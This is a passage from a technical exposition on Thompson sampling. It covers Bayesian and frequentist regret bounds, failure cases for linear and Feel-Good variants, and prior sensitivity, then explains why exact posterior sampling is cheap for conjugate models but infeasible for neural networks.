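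$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected regret in round }t)^2}{I_t}.$$

To bound it, write $p_a$ for the current probability that $a$ is best, $m_a$ for the reward the agent expects from $a$, and $m_{a|b}$ for the reward it would expect from $a$ on learning that $b$ is best. The best action is $a$ with probability $p_a$, and then it pays $m_{a|a}$ on average. By probability matching, the agent also takes $a$ with probability $p_a$, but then it receives only $m_a$ on average, because its random draw tells it nothing new. The expected regret in the round is therefore

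$$\sum_a p_a\,(m_{a|a}-m_a).$$

The information gain has a similar form. It is the average, over the action $a$ that the agent takes and the action $b$ that is really best, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the rewards of $a$ if $b$ is best and the rewards the agent currently predicts for $a$. Pinsker's inequality says that for rewards between 0 and 1 this divergence is at least $2(m_{a|b}-m_a)^2$. All the terms are positive, so dropping those with $a\neq b$ can only lower the total:

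$$I_t\;\ge\;2\sum_{a,b}p_a p_b\,(m_{a|b}-m_a)^2\;\ge\;2\sum_a p_a^2\,(m_{a|a}-m_a)^2.$$

The square of a sum of $K$ numbers is at most $K$ times the sum of their squares (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). Applied to the regret, this gives

$$\Big(\sum_a p_a(m_{a|a}-m_a)\Big)^2\le K\sum_a p_a^2(m_{a|a}-m_a)^2\le\frac{K}{2}\,I_t,$$

so $\Gamma_t\le K/2$ in every round.

It remains to add up the rounds. The expected regret in round $t$ is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 K I_t}$. A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz, this time over the $T$ rounds, bounds the total by $\sqrt{\tfrac12 K T}$ times the square root of all the information the agent expects to gain. That information can't exceed the entropy it started with. Hence

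$$BR(T)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,H^*\,T}.$$

With 10 actions equally likely to be best and 10,000 steps, $H^*$ is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, and the regret bound is about 339, or 0.034 per step. If the prior instead gives one action a 91% chance of being best and the other nine 1% each, $H^*$ is 0.50 and the bound drops to 158.

For the doctor who knows that A cures 60% of patients and thinks B equally likely to cure 40% or 80%, the expected regret for the first patient is 0.1. Thompson sampling chooses B half the time, and one result on B reduces the entropy by 0.086 on average, so the expected information gain is 0.043. The ratio is $0.1^2/0.043$, or 0.23, well below the limit of 1 for two actions.

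Russo and Van Roy had earlier found a different proof through upper confidence bounds, which Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, sharpened. Let $U_t(a)$ be any upper bound on action $a$'s average reward that one could compute from the history. Given the history, the best action $a^*$ and the chosen action $a_t$ have the same distribution, so $U_t(a^*)$ and $U_t(a_t)$ have the same average. The expected regret in a round is therefore

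$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(a^*)-U_t(a^*)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[U_t(a_t)-\mu(a_t)\big].$$

The left term is small or negative if $U_t$ is a valid bound, and the right term shrinks as the agent gains experience with the actions it takes. The agent never computes $U_t$, so the proof can use whichever bound works best. Bubeck and Liu proved that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is at most $14\sqrt{KT}$ for every prior. For some priors no algorithm can get below $\sqrt{KT}/20$, so the rate in $K$ and $T$ is optimal. But the constant 14 is large. With 10 actions and 10,000 steps, their bound is 4,427, and the information-ratio bound is smaller unless there are more than about $10^{170}$ actions.

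The information ratio also falls when one action's result is evidence about the others. If the agent sees the reward every action would have given after each round, the ratio is at most 1/2 regardless of the number of actions. The general bound of $K/2$ applies to the neural bandit, whose prior is known and whose rewards are 0 or 1. For 1,000 actions and 50,000 steps, it gives a regret of at most 13,141, or 0.26 per step. This guarantee is weak because it does not account for one network producing all the rewards.

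When there are many actions, $H^*$ can be large even if many of the actions are nearly the same. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) instead bounds regret using only the information needed to learn an approximate version of the unknown $\theta$, which is enough for low regret when actions are related.

*First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) shows that Bayesian regret can be low even when Thompson sampling does badly on some problems. It studies a harder setting, where the prior covers whole sequences of losses that may change over time. For some priors, Thompson sampling has regret proportional to $T$ with constant probability. The average stays low because regret on other sequences is far below zero, which can happen when an agent that changes its choices beats the best fixed action.

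### Linear rewards

In a linear bandit, each action is a list of $d$ known numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with $d$ unknown weights. Russo and Van Roy's argument also applies here with $d$ in place of $K$, so Bayesian regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 dH^*T}$. If the neural bandit's rewards were linear in its 100 numbers per action, the bound would fall from 13,141 to 4,156. Even with no limit on the number of actions, Bayesian regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better in general.

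The frequentist bounds are worse. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves a bound of order $d\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms, that holds even if an adversary picks the contexts. The proof covers a modified rule that multiplies the posterior's standard deviations by roughly $\sqrt d$ before sampling. The bound exceeds the optimum by a factor of $\sqrt d$, or 10 when there are 100 weights. Optimistic algorithms reach order $d\sqrt T$, but they can take too much computation to run when the action set is large.

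For several years nobody knew whether the widening was necessary. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) settled this by constructing problems on which the unmodified rule has regret proportional to $T$ for a number of rounds exponential in $d$. The paper concludes that order $d\sqrt{dT}$ is the best possible bound for the rule. Strictly, its examples show only that the widening, which is the source of the extra $\sqrt d$, can't be dropped in general.

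One of their examples has only three actions. Take 30,000 unknown weights in three blocks of 10,000. The agent believes that each weight comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, but the true mean is 0.2. The agent can:

- do nothing, for a reward of 0;
- take a narrow action, which pays $-1/100$ of the sum of the first block, or about −20;
- take a broad action, which pays the same plus $1/100$ of the sum of the other two blocks, or about +20.

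With probability 1/4 the agent starts with the narrow action and receives about −20. Because the assumed noise also has variance 1, the agent attributes half of the bad result to noise and half to the weights, and expects −10 from the narrow action. It also expects −10 from the broad action, which shares the first block, with a standard deviation of only 1.6. The chance that a draw makes the broad action look better than doing nothing is about one in eight billion, so the agent does nothing, learns nothing, and loses 20 in every round. Its draws are exact, and its only mistake is a prior mean that is off by a fifth of a standard deviation for each weight, but these errors add up over the thousands of weights that the broad action uses.

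Hamidi and Bayati explain such failures geometrically. The agent finds the best action only if the randomness in its draw offsets its underestimate of that action. In $d$ dimensions, a random draw moves the estimate of any one action by only about $1/\sqrt d$ of the draw's total length. This is enough if the estimation error also points in a random direction, as it does when the prior and the noise model are right. If the error lines up with the best action, the draw is too small by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, and widening the posterior by that factor fixes the problem. The agent can also fail when its data are of better quality than it assumes, and one of Hamidi and Bayati's examples of failure has no reward noise.

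In simulations of ordinary problems with 50 weights and 100 actions per round, the widened rule had much higher regret than the plain rule. A rule that widened by a fixed factor of 5, except when the uncertainty was concentrated in a few directions, had regret much closer to the plain rule's.

### Feel-Good Thompson sampling

Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that Thompson sampling can fail even without thousands of dimensions. Suppose there are two actions and 1,000 candidate models, all equally likely at the start. Every model predicts an average reward of 0.5 for the first action. For the second action, the true model predicts 1 and the 999 others predict 0.4 or less. Until the agent draws the true model, it takes the first action, and the result is equally likely under every model, so the posterior doesn't change.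 This lasts about 1,000 rounds on average, and the agent loses an expected reward of 0.5 in each. The failure adds little to the regret averaged over the prior, because the prior gives this problem a weight of only 1 in 1,000.

Zhang's remedy is to favour models that predict high rewards. The agent draws $\theta$ from the distribution proportional to

$$P(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{s<t}\Big[\eta\,\big(f_\theta(x_s,a_s)-r_s\big)^2-\lambda\min\big(b,\,\max_a f_\theta(x_s,a)\big)\Big]\Big),$$

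where $x_s$ is the context in round $s$ and $f_\theta(x,a)$ is the average reward that model $\theta$ predicts. The squared term penalises a model for predicting past rewards badly, with strength $\eta$. The other term is the Feel-Good bonus. It rewards a model for each past round according to the highest reward the model thinks was available then, up to a cap of $b$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary Thompson sampling with bell-curve noise.

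In the example, the true model's highest prediction is 1 and every other model's is 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, each round multiplies the odds of the true model by $e^{0.05}$, even if the agent has only taken the first action. After 138 rounds, the true model is about as likely as the other 999 combined.

The proof makes clear why this closes the gap. Zhang splits the regret in a round into two parts:

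$$\big[f_{\theta_t}(x_t,a_t)-\mu(a_t)\big]-\big[\max_a f_{\theta_t}(x_t,a)-\mu(a^*)\big].$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the drawn model $\theta_t$ overestimates the reward of the action taken, and data about that action corrects this error. The second bracket is the true best reward minus the best reward the drawn model predicts. Averaged over the prior, this difference is zero because the drawn model and the true one have the same distribution. On a fixed problem, however, the draws may underestimate the best reward round after round, which adds to the regret. The bonus prevents this by making such models less likely to be drawn.

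For linear rewards, the resulting frequentist regret is of order $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$, which is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. For $N$ candidate models and $K$ actions, it is at most $4\sqrt{(K+2)\,T\ln N}$, which has the best possible order. These bounds require the true reward function to be among the candidates and $\lambda$ to be of order $1/\sqrt T$, so the agent needs a rough idea of the horizon. The agent also no longer samples from its posterior, so it loses the formulas that make sampling easy in simple models. In Zhang's simulation of a linear problem with 100 weights, the bonus reduced regret, but Zhang drew the samples approximately, using a random walk.

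### Sensitivity to the prior

A confident but mistaken prior can cause large regret even when only one number is unknown. Suppose A is known to cure 60% of patients, B really cures 80%, and the doctor starts with the belief Beta(1,21) about B, as if 20 patients had failed on it. The probability of drawing a rate above 60% for B is $0.4^{21}$, or about one in 230 million. In practice the doctor will never try B, so the regret is 0.2 per patient. The frequentist theorems for separate actions avoid this by specifying a broad prior.

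Thompson sampling's regret guarantee can depend on which broad prior it uses. For Gaussian rewards with unknown means and variances, *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (2013) proves that Thompson sampling reaches the Lai-Robbins rate under a family of priors with parameter $\alpha$ when $\alpha<0$. These "conservative" priors give more weight to large variances. The constant in the bound grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

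With a good prior, Thompson sampling can have lower regret than the Lai-Robbins bound allows. Bubeck and Liu consider an agent that knows the average rewards of two actions but not which action has which. Its regret is at most $\Delta+578/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two averages. This limit is large, about 2,900 for a gap of 0.2, but it doesn't grow with the number of rounds $T$. The Lai-Robbins bound doesn't apply here because it covers only agents that do well on every problem.

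Learning more slowly can limit the damage from misleading early data. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors*, raise the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one above.) With $\alpha=1/2$, a treatment that has cured 6 of 10 patients gets the belief Beta(4,3) instead of Beta(7,5), which has nearly the same mean but is narrower. They prove a frequentist regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ for a wide class of priors, whether or not the posterior has a closed form. The proof doesn't extend to $\alpha=1$, the ordinary posterior. In their experiments, when the main danger was settling on a close second-best action, regret in the worst runs was highest near $\alpha=1$. But a smaller $\alpha$ also makes the agent hold on to a wrong prior for longer.

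### Confidence intervals from the collected data

After a trial, the doctor usually wants an estimate of each cure rate with a confidence interval. Low regret doesn't guarantee that the usual formulas work, because the number of patients who received each treatment depended on the rewards. A treatment whose early patients do badly by chance gets fewer patients later, so its average has less chance to recover.

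The problem is worst when two treatments are equally good. Regret is then zero whichever one the agent chooses, but the share of patients that each treatment receives under Thompson sampling need not converge to a fixed value, and can differ between runs however long the trial lasts. The standard theory of confidence intervals assumes that each treatment's sample size approaches a predictable number, a property statisticians call stability.

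Halder and colleagues (2025) proposed restoring stability by widening the distribution from which the agent draws, and proved that this works for two actions with Gaussian rewards. In *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, Yan and Zhong (2026) extended the result to more general rewards and any fixed number of actions, however many are tied for best. They multiply the variance of each draw by a factor $\sigma$ that grows slowly with $T$. The tied best actions then receive equal shares of the tries in the long run, and a worse action with gap $\Delta$ gets about $2\sigma\ln(T/\sigma)/\Delta^2$ tries. Ordinary averages and confidence intervals are then valid for large $T$. Adding a bonus to each action's average instead of increasing the variance has the same effect.

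A larger $\sigma$ leads to more exploration. With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 460 tries of the worse action at $\sigma=1$ and about 1,220 at $\sigma=3$. Yan and Zhong point out that $\sigma$ may grow as slowly as $\ln\ln\ln T$, which would make the extra exploration negligible. But $\ln\ln\ln T$ doesn't reach 1 until $T$ is about 3.8 million, so the theorem offers little guidance for a trial of ordinary size.

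### What the theorems assume

Every Bayesian proof above uses the fact that, given the history, the chosen action and the best action have the same distribution. This is true only if the agent draws from the exact posterior, and a fixed amount of error in the sampling distribution can make regret grow in proportion to $T$. Widened and Feel-Good draws depart from the posterior on purpose. Their proofs account for this change but still assume exact draws from the altered distribution.

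The likelihood also has to be right, or nearly so. The Bayesian bounds need both the true prior and the true likelihood. The frequentist bounds don't need a true prior, but most of them need a model that can represent the rewards. Thompson sampling with a separate Gaussian draw for each action is an exception, since its bounds hold for any rewards in a fixed range. Zhang shows that if the closest candidate model's predictions are wrong by up to $\delta$, the regret bound for $K$ actions grows by at most about $12\sqrt{K+2}\,\delta$ per round. With two actions and an error of 0.001, that is 0.024 per round, and it doesn't shrink over time.

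Finally, the theorems do not account for computation. The bound of 13,141 for the neural bandit is the same however long each of the 50,000 draws takes. Hu and colleagues do count draws, for actions that share no unknowns. Ordinary Thompson sampling makes one draw per action per round, or 50 million for 1,000 actions and 50,000 rounds. In one of Hu and colleagues' variants, the agent makes a batch of draws for an action only when it has new data about that action, and uses the highest draw until the next batch. Each draw must still be exact, but the total number of draws no longer depends on the number of actions. Batches of roughly $\ln T$ draws raise the regret bound from order $\ln T$ to order $(\ln T)^2$, and keeping it at order $\ln T$ takes batches of more than $\sqrt T$ draws.

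## Where an exact posterior draw is cheap

A draw is exact if its probability distribution is the posterior itself, ignoring rounding errors and the use of pseudo-random numbers. The agent can get an exact draw by drawing $\theta'$ from the prior, keeping it with probability $P(H \mid \theta')$, and otherwise throwing it away and trying again. The values it keeps are distributed in proportion to prior times likelihood, as Bayes' rule requires. This works for any model whose likelihood the agent can compute, including a neural network, but it can take a very long time. With uniform priors, and data of 6 recoveries in 10 patients on A and 1 in 2 on B, the agent keeps one draw in 13,860 on average. The number of draws needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of patients.

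The agent has to update the posterior after each reward and then draw from it before the next action. For exact sampling to be fast, both steps must take little compute in every round, however long the history gets.

### Counting successes and failures

The easiest case is a set of unrelated actions with rewards of 0 or 1. The belief about each action is a Beta distribution, and each result adds 1 to one of the distribution's two parameters. The Beta prior is called conjugate to this likelihood because the posterior stays in the same family. With 1,000 actions, the agent stores 2,000 numbers and updates one of them each round.

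The draw is simple too. The seventh smallest of 11 independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 is an exact draw from Beta(7,5). Software uses faster methods whose running time hardly depends on the counts.

Conjugacy also explains why the commuter with 184,756 possible routes needs so little computation. Russo and colleagues assume that the logarithms of each road segment's average time and of its daily variation follow bell curves. The belief about a segment then keeps that shape, so a mean and a variance describe it. The map has 220 segments, so 440 numbers cover every route. Finding the fastest route under the drawn times is a shortest-path problem, which a computer solves quickly.

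### Scoring a list of models

If there are only finitely many candidate models, the agent can store a score for each one, its prior times its likelihood, and update the scores after every reward. To draw a model, it picks a uniformly random number between 0 and the total score, then adds up the scores in order until the sum passes that number. The last model added is the draw. The doctor who thinks B cures either 40% or 80% of patients has two candidate models.

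The models on the list can be of any kind, including neural networks. If the neural bandit's network came from a known list of a million networks, each update would take about 7.7 billion multiplications, because running one action through one network takes about 7,700. At a trillion multiplications a second, all 50,000 rounds would take about six minutes.

Scoring every possibility becomes impractical when the list is long. Suppose a treatment combines 30 ingredients, each of which either helps or doesn't. The agent can score all of the roughly one billion combinations in a moment. With 60 ingredients there are about $10^{18}$, and one update takes 13 days at a trillion scores a second. If each of the neural bandit's 7,702 weights could take only two values, the number of possible networks would have 2,319 digits. A shorter list, such as a million networks drawn at random from the prior,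 gives exact draws only for a different prior, one that includes only the listed networks. As rewards come in, nearly all the probability moves to the few listed networks that fit best, even if none of them is close to the truth.

The agent has to list every combination of parameter values only when the data link the parameters. If treatments A and B each have 101 possible cure rates, there are 10,201 combinations, but a result on A is no evidence about B. The agent can therefore keep two lists of 101 and draw from each separately. This doesn't work when the reward depends on all 60 ingredients at once.

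### Linear rewards with Gaussian noise

A linear model links the actions and still has an exact formula, even though each weight can take any value. Let the reward of an action with features $x$ be $x^\top\theta$, the weighted sum of its $d$ features, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let the prior on $\theta$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and precision matrix $\Lambda_0$. (The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair.) After the agent has taken actions $x_s$ and received rewards $r_s$, the posterior is Gaussian with precision $\Lambda$ and mean $m$:

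$$\Lambda=\Lambda_0+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_s x_s x_s^\top,\qquad b=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_s r_s x_s,\qquad m=\Lambda^{-1}b.$$

This is because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic. Each reward adds another quadratic function of $\theta$ to the log prior, so the sum is still quadratic.

Take two weights with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1. The agent tries the action $x=(1,1)$ and receives a reward of 3. Then

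$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad m=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&-1/3\\-1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The agent has learned about the sum of the two weights, whose variance falls from 2 to 2/3, but not about their difference, whose variance is still 2. The negative covariance means that if one weight is higher than expected, the other is probably lower.

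To draw $\theta'$, the agent takes three steps:

1. Factor the precision matrix as $\Lambda=LL^\top$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal. This is the Cholesky factorization.
2. Draw a list $z$ of $d$ independent numbers from the standard bell curve.
3. Solve $L^\top w=z$, starting from the last entry of $w$ and working back, and set $\theta'=m+w$.

The covariance of $w$ is $(LL^\top)^{-1}$, which is $\Lambda^{-1}$, so the draw is exact. In the example, step 3 amounts to $w_2=0.82\,z_2$ and $w_1=0.71\,z_1-0.5\,w_2$.

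Updating $\Lambda$ after a reward takes about $d^2$ operations, and factoring it takes about $d^3/3$. *High-dimensional Gaussian sampling* (Vono, Dobigeon and Chainais, 2020) reports that $d=1{,}000$ requires 334 million operations and 4 megabytes of memory. For $d$ equal to a million, the figures are about $3\times10^{17}$ operations and 4 terabytes. With 100 features, as in the neural bandit, factoring afresh in each of 50,000 rounds takes 17 billion operations in total, or a few seconds on a laptop. A standard routine avoids most of this work by updating $L$ after each new reward in about $d^2$ operations.

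Choosing the action is often easy as well, because with $\theta'$ fixed the agent only has to maximise a weighted sum. Agrawal and Goyal point out that this stays efficient even for some infinite sets of actions. Their widened version of Thompson sampling needs no more computation, since it only multiplies $w$ by a constant.

The noise variance doesn't have to be known. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, use a conjugate prior for the variance and the weights together, which adds two numbers to the summary. The agent draws a variance, then weights given that variance.

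Exact sampling takes little compute for some large problems because most entries of $\Lambda$ are zero. If $\Lambda$ is diagonal, the agent can draw each weight separately. In Vono and colleagues' example, a map of 544 German regions, only neighbours interact directly. Listing the regions in a good order puts all the nonzero entries within 43 places of the diagonal, which reduces the computation for the factorization by a factor of about 50. Reordering helps much less for three-dimensional grids, according to *Accelerated Gibbs sampling of normal distributions using matrix splittings and polynomials* (2015). Neural networks don't generally have this sparse structure, because every weight can affect the same output.

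The agent can also draw $w$ without factoring anything. It draws random weights $\theta_0$ from the prior and a random noise value $\epsilon_s$ with variance $\sigma^2$ for each past reward, and then solves

$$\Lambda w=\Lambda_0\theta_0+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_s\epsilon_s x_s.$$

The right-hand side has covariance $\Lambda$, so $w$ has covariance $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda\Lambda^{-1}=\Lambda^{-1}$, which is the posterior covariance. Keeping one such $w$ and revising it after each reward takes only about $d^2$ operations, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* why this isn't exact in a bandit problem. The agent chose its past actions using the same $w$, so those actions are evidence about $w$, and given that history $w$ no longer has the right distribution. Drawing all the noise again in every round fixes the problem, but the computation per round then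 grows with the length of the history.

### Why these cases work

In each of these cases a summary of fixed length holds everything in the data that the posterior needs. The summary is two counters per action, or one score per model, or $\Lambda$ and $b$. The likelihoods share a form that makes this possible:

$$\ln P(H\mid\theta)=\sum_j S_j(H)\,g_j(\theta)+\text{a term that doesn't depend on }\theta.$$

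The functions $g_j$ are fixed in advance, and each new reward only adds a term to each $S_j$. For one treatment with $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the sum is $s\ln\theta+f\ln(1-\theta)$. In the mid-1930s Pitman, Koopman and Darmois showed that, under mild conditions, this is essentially the only form of likelihood for repeated continuous measurements from one distribution whose summary doesn't grow with the data.

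A short summary of the data does not guarantee an efficient exact draw, though. The neural bandit has such a summary, since its 1,000 actions never change and 2,000 counters record every success and failure, but we lack an efficient way to use those counters to draw a network from the exact posterior. Even a linear model can have this problem. If each weight must be either $-1$ or $+1$, then $\Lambda$ and $b$ still summarise the data perfectly, but the posterior covers $2^d$ combinations and nobody knows an efficient way to draw from it exactly in general.

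### From linear to logistic

In many applications the reward is a yes or a no, such as a click or a recovery, and the features affect its probability. The usual model is logistic:

$$P(r=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x^\top\theta}}.$$

Only the step from the weighted sum to the reward has changed, but a success now adds $-\ln(1+e^{-x^\top\theta})$ to the logarithm of the posterior, and this term is not quadratic in $\theta$. A success is strong evidence against a weighted sum of $-5$, but it hardly distinguishes 5 from 50, because both make success almost certain. With Gaussian noise, a reward of 1 is equally strong evidence against predictions that are too high and too low by the same amount.

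These curved terms do not combine into a fixed set of numbers when the features keep changing, as they do in a contextual bandit. The agent must go through the whole history to compute the posterior density at a single $\theta$, even up to a constant. The integral needed to normalize the density has no closed form. The neural bandit would have these difficulties even if its network were linear, because a softmax over two outputs is the logistic function of their difference.

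The logistic posterior is intractable only in the sense that it has no formula. With a Gaussian prior, it has a single peak and falls away smoothly. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior, can get arbitrarily close to it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with $d$, though each draw is still slightly off after any fixed number of steps. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, Anand and Liaw (2025) list logistic bandits among the settings with exact posteriors, but they sample from those posteriors with MCMC.

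Russo and colleagues ran into the same problem when they replaced the travel time for each segment with one yes-or-no rating of the whole trip, with a logistic probability that depends on the total time. The conjugate update no longer works with this feedback. Gibbs sampling, an MCMC method that redraws one unknown at a time, gave a close approximation in well under a minute per draw. That would be fast enough for a real commuter, but it was too slow for thousands of simulations with hundreds of trips each, so they switched to two faster methods. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable $\theta$ and fits a Gaussian whose curvature matches the posterior's there, so the three-step draw above works again. The bootstrap refits the model to randomly resampled data. Regret per trip shrank towards zero with both methods.

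### If a network's posterior were Gaussian

The posterior over a neural network's weights is not Gaussian. Even if it were, and the agent already had $m$ and $\Lambda$, it would still have to store and factor a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. The table gives the memory and time this would take for several models, assuming 4 bytes (single precision) per entry and a trillion operations per second.

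| Model | Weights | Matrix entries | Memory | Time to factor once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 100 features | 100 | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes | under a microsecond |
| Neural bandit | 7,702 | 59 million | 237 megabytes | 0.15 seconds |
| Part of ResNet-18 | 42,438 | 1.8 billion | 7.2 gigabytes | 25 seconds |
| All of ResNet-18 | 11,168,000 | 125 trillion | 500 terabytes | 15 years |

Exact sampling is manageable for the neural bandit, where factoring the matrix from scratch in all 50,000 rounds would take about two hours. In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) could compute a full covariance matrix for at most 42,438 weights, or 0.38%, of ResNet-18, an image classifier that is small by current standards. Storing the full matrix for a language model with 7 billion weights would take about 200 million terabytes, or about 100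 million if only half of the symmetric matrix were stored.

An exact draw can also use a matrix whose size depends on the number of observations instead of the number of parameters, which helps when there are few observations. But *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images with 100 outputs for each. That makes 5 million observations, and the matrix would take up 100 terabytes.

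They avoided both matrices by using the random-noise equation above. Its solution $w$ also minimises a sum of squares, so the kind of optimiser that trains networks can find it without storing $\Lambda$. They applied this to a linear approximation of ResNet-18 around its trained weights. The draw would be exact for that linear model if the optimiser reached the minimum, but in practice it stops early, so the samples are not exact. On a smaller network, where they could compare with exact draws, the predictions stopped improving while the squared error in the weights was still about half the squared length of the exact draw. The remaining error had little effect on the predictions.

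Drawing these samples was also too slow to repeat in every round. For ResNet-18, one pass of fitting the mean, drawing two samples and adjusting the strength of the prior took 45 minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU. An agent that repeated this from scratch in each of 50,000 rounds would need more than four years.

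## Why exact sampling is infeasible for neural networks

The draws that took 45 minutes on ResNet-18 came from a linear approximation of the network. Drawing from the posterior of the network itself is harder. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs regardless of the algorithm, gives stronger reasons for this than the usual explanation, which is that the posterior involves an integral nobody can compute. But each complexity argument covers only particular networks and histories, and none covers the neural bandit exactly.

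### Keeping the whole history

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, $\Lambda$ and $b$ hold everything in the data that the posterior needs. A single ReLU unit is enough to break this. Suppose a drug does nothing below an unknown dose $c$, and above it the benefit rises steadily, so that the average reward at dose $x$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)$. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, a patient who takes dose $x_s$ and has reward $r_s$ adds

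$$-\tfrac12\big(r_s-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_s-c)\big)^2$$

to the logarithm of the posterior. As a function of $c$, this is a parabola below $x_s$ and a constant above it, and at $c=x_s$ its slope jumps by exactly $r_s$. After 1,000 patients on different doses, the log posterior has 1,000 kinks. Anyone with the curve could read each dose from the position of a kink and each reward from its size. The curve therefore contains all the data, and no summary of fixed length can replace it.

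The agent can still keep the full history, since all 50,000 of the neural bandit's actions and rewards fit in 20 megabytes. Evaluating the posterior density at one set of weights, up to a constant, then takes 385 million multiplications, or less than a millisecond at a trillion per second. (The neural bandit can use its 2,000 counters instead of the full history.) Without a fixed-size summary, the computation per update can't stay fixed, but the computation needed to evaluate the posterior grows only in proportion to the history. The feasibility of exact sampling therefore depends on how many evaluations one draw takes.

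### The normalizing constant

For a neural network, the normalizing constant (the denominator in Bayes' rule) is an integral over all the weights, and the neural bandit has 7,702 of them. This integral has no closed form, and summing the integrand over a grid is infeasible in so many dimensions.

But sampling doesn't require the denominator. Drawing from the prior and discarding most of the draws is slow but exact, and it never uses the denominator. MCMC uses the ratio of the posterior densities at the proposed and current weights, so the denominator cancels.

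Sampling can also be hard when the normalizing constant is known exactly. A one-way permutation is a function that rearranges the strings of $n$ bits and is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to invert. Suppose the prior over input strings is uniform and the output is observed. Each output comes from exactly one input, so the normalizing constant is exactly $2^{-n}$ and the posterior puts all its probability on that input. Drawing a sample from the posterior would therefore invert the function.

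### Separate peaks

MCMC explores by small steps. If the posterior has several peaks separated by regions of very low probability, a walk that starts near one peak may take an enormous number of steps to reach another. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) describes the posterior of a one-hidden-layer network as "intrinsically multi-modal", meaning it has many peaks by nature.

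Some of the posterior's peaks are copies of one another. If two units in a hidden layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. The neural bandit's two layers of 50 units can be ordered in $50!\cdot 50!$ ways, or about $9\times10^{128}$. When the prior treats the units of a layer alike, as it does if their weights are independent draws from one distribution, the weight settings for all these orderings have the same posterior density.

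The huge number of copies is not evidence that exact sampling is difficult, because the copies all predict the same rewards. An agent could sample only from the region where each layer's units are ordered by bias and still choose every action with the right probability.

Peaks that predict different rewards are another matter. Consider a network with two ReLU units whose weights are opposite, so that

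$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-w\cdot x)=|w\cdot x|.$$

Suppose the agent has observed, with almost no noise, that the actions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each give a reward of 1. Each of the two weights is then close to 1 or $-1$, so the posterior has four peaks. The peaks at $w$ and $-w$ represent the same reward function, but the weights $(1,1)$ predict a reward of 2 for the action $(1,1)$, while the weights $(1,-1)$ predict 0. If the agent's random walk never leaves the peak at $(1,1)$, the agent will be certain of a reward of 2 when 0 is equally likely. With 100 inputs, each tried once on its own, $2^{99}$ different reward functions fit equally well.

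Even so, having many peaks does not alone make sampling hard. In this example, the agent can toss a coin for the sign of each weight. Sampling becomes hard when the agent doesn't know where the peaks are or how much probability each one holds.

Chak (2026), in *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling*, works out when this is fatal for algorithms that learn about a distribution only by evaluating its density and slope at chosen points. The distributions have $d$ dimensions. The curvature of the log density is never more than $L$ in size, and outside a ball of radius $R$ the log density curves downwards by at least $m$. Polynomially many evaluations are enough if

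$$7\sqrt L\,R\,(1+L/m)^{3/2}\le\sqrt{d-1}.$$

In high dimensions, a small ball holds almost none of the probability, so the algorithm can flatten the density there and correct for it afterwards by reweighting. But if $\sqrt L\,R\ge 208\sqrt{d\ln(1+L/m)}$, any algorithm of this kind needs exponentially many evaluations for some distributions. For 7,702 dimensions and $L=m$, the two thresholds for $\sqrt L\,R$ are about 4.4 and 15,200, and the range between them is undecided. Chak also proves that under a slightly weaker condition on the tails, exponentially many evaluations can be necessary even when the distribution has only one peak. For large Bayesian neural networks, Chak verifies that the reweighting step works, but has no general guarantee for sampling the flattened density.

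These lower bounds require no unproved assumptions, but they are limited because they treat the density as a black box, whereas an agent knows its network's formula and might exploit it.

### A draw can solve a hard puzzle

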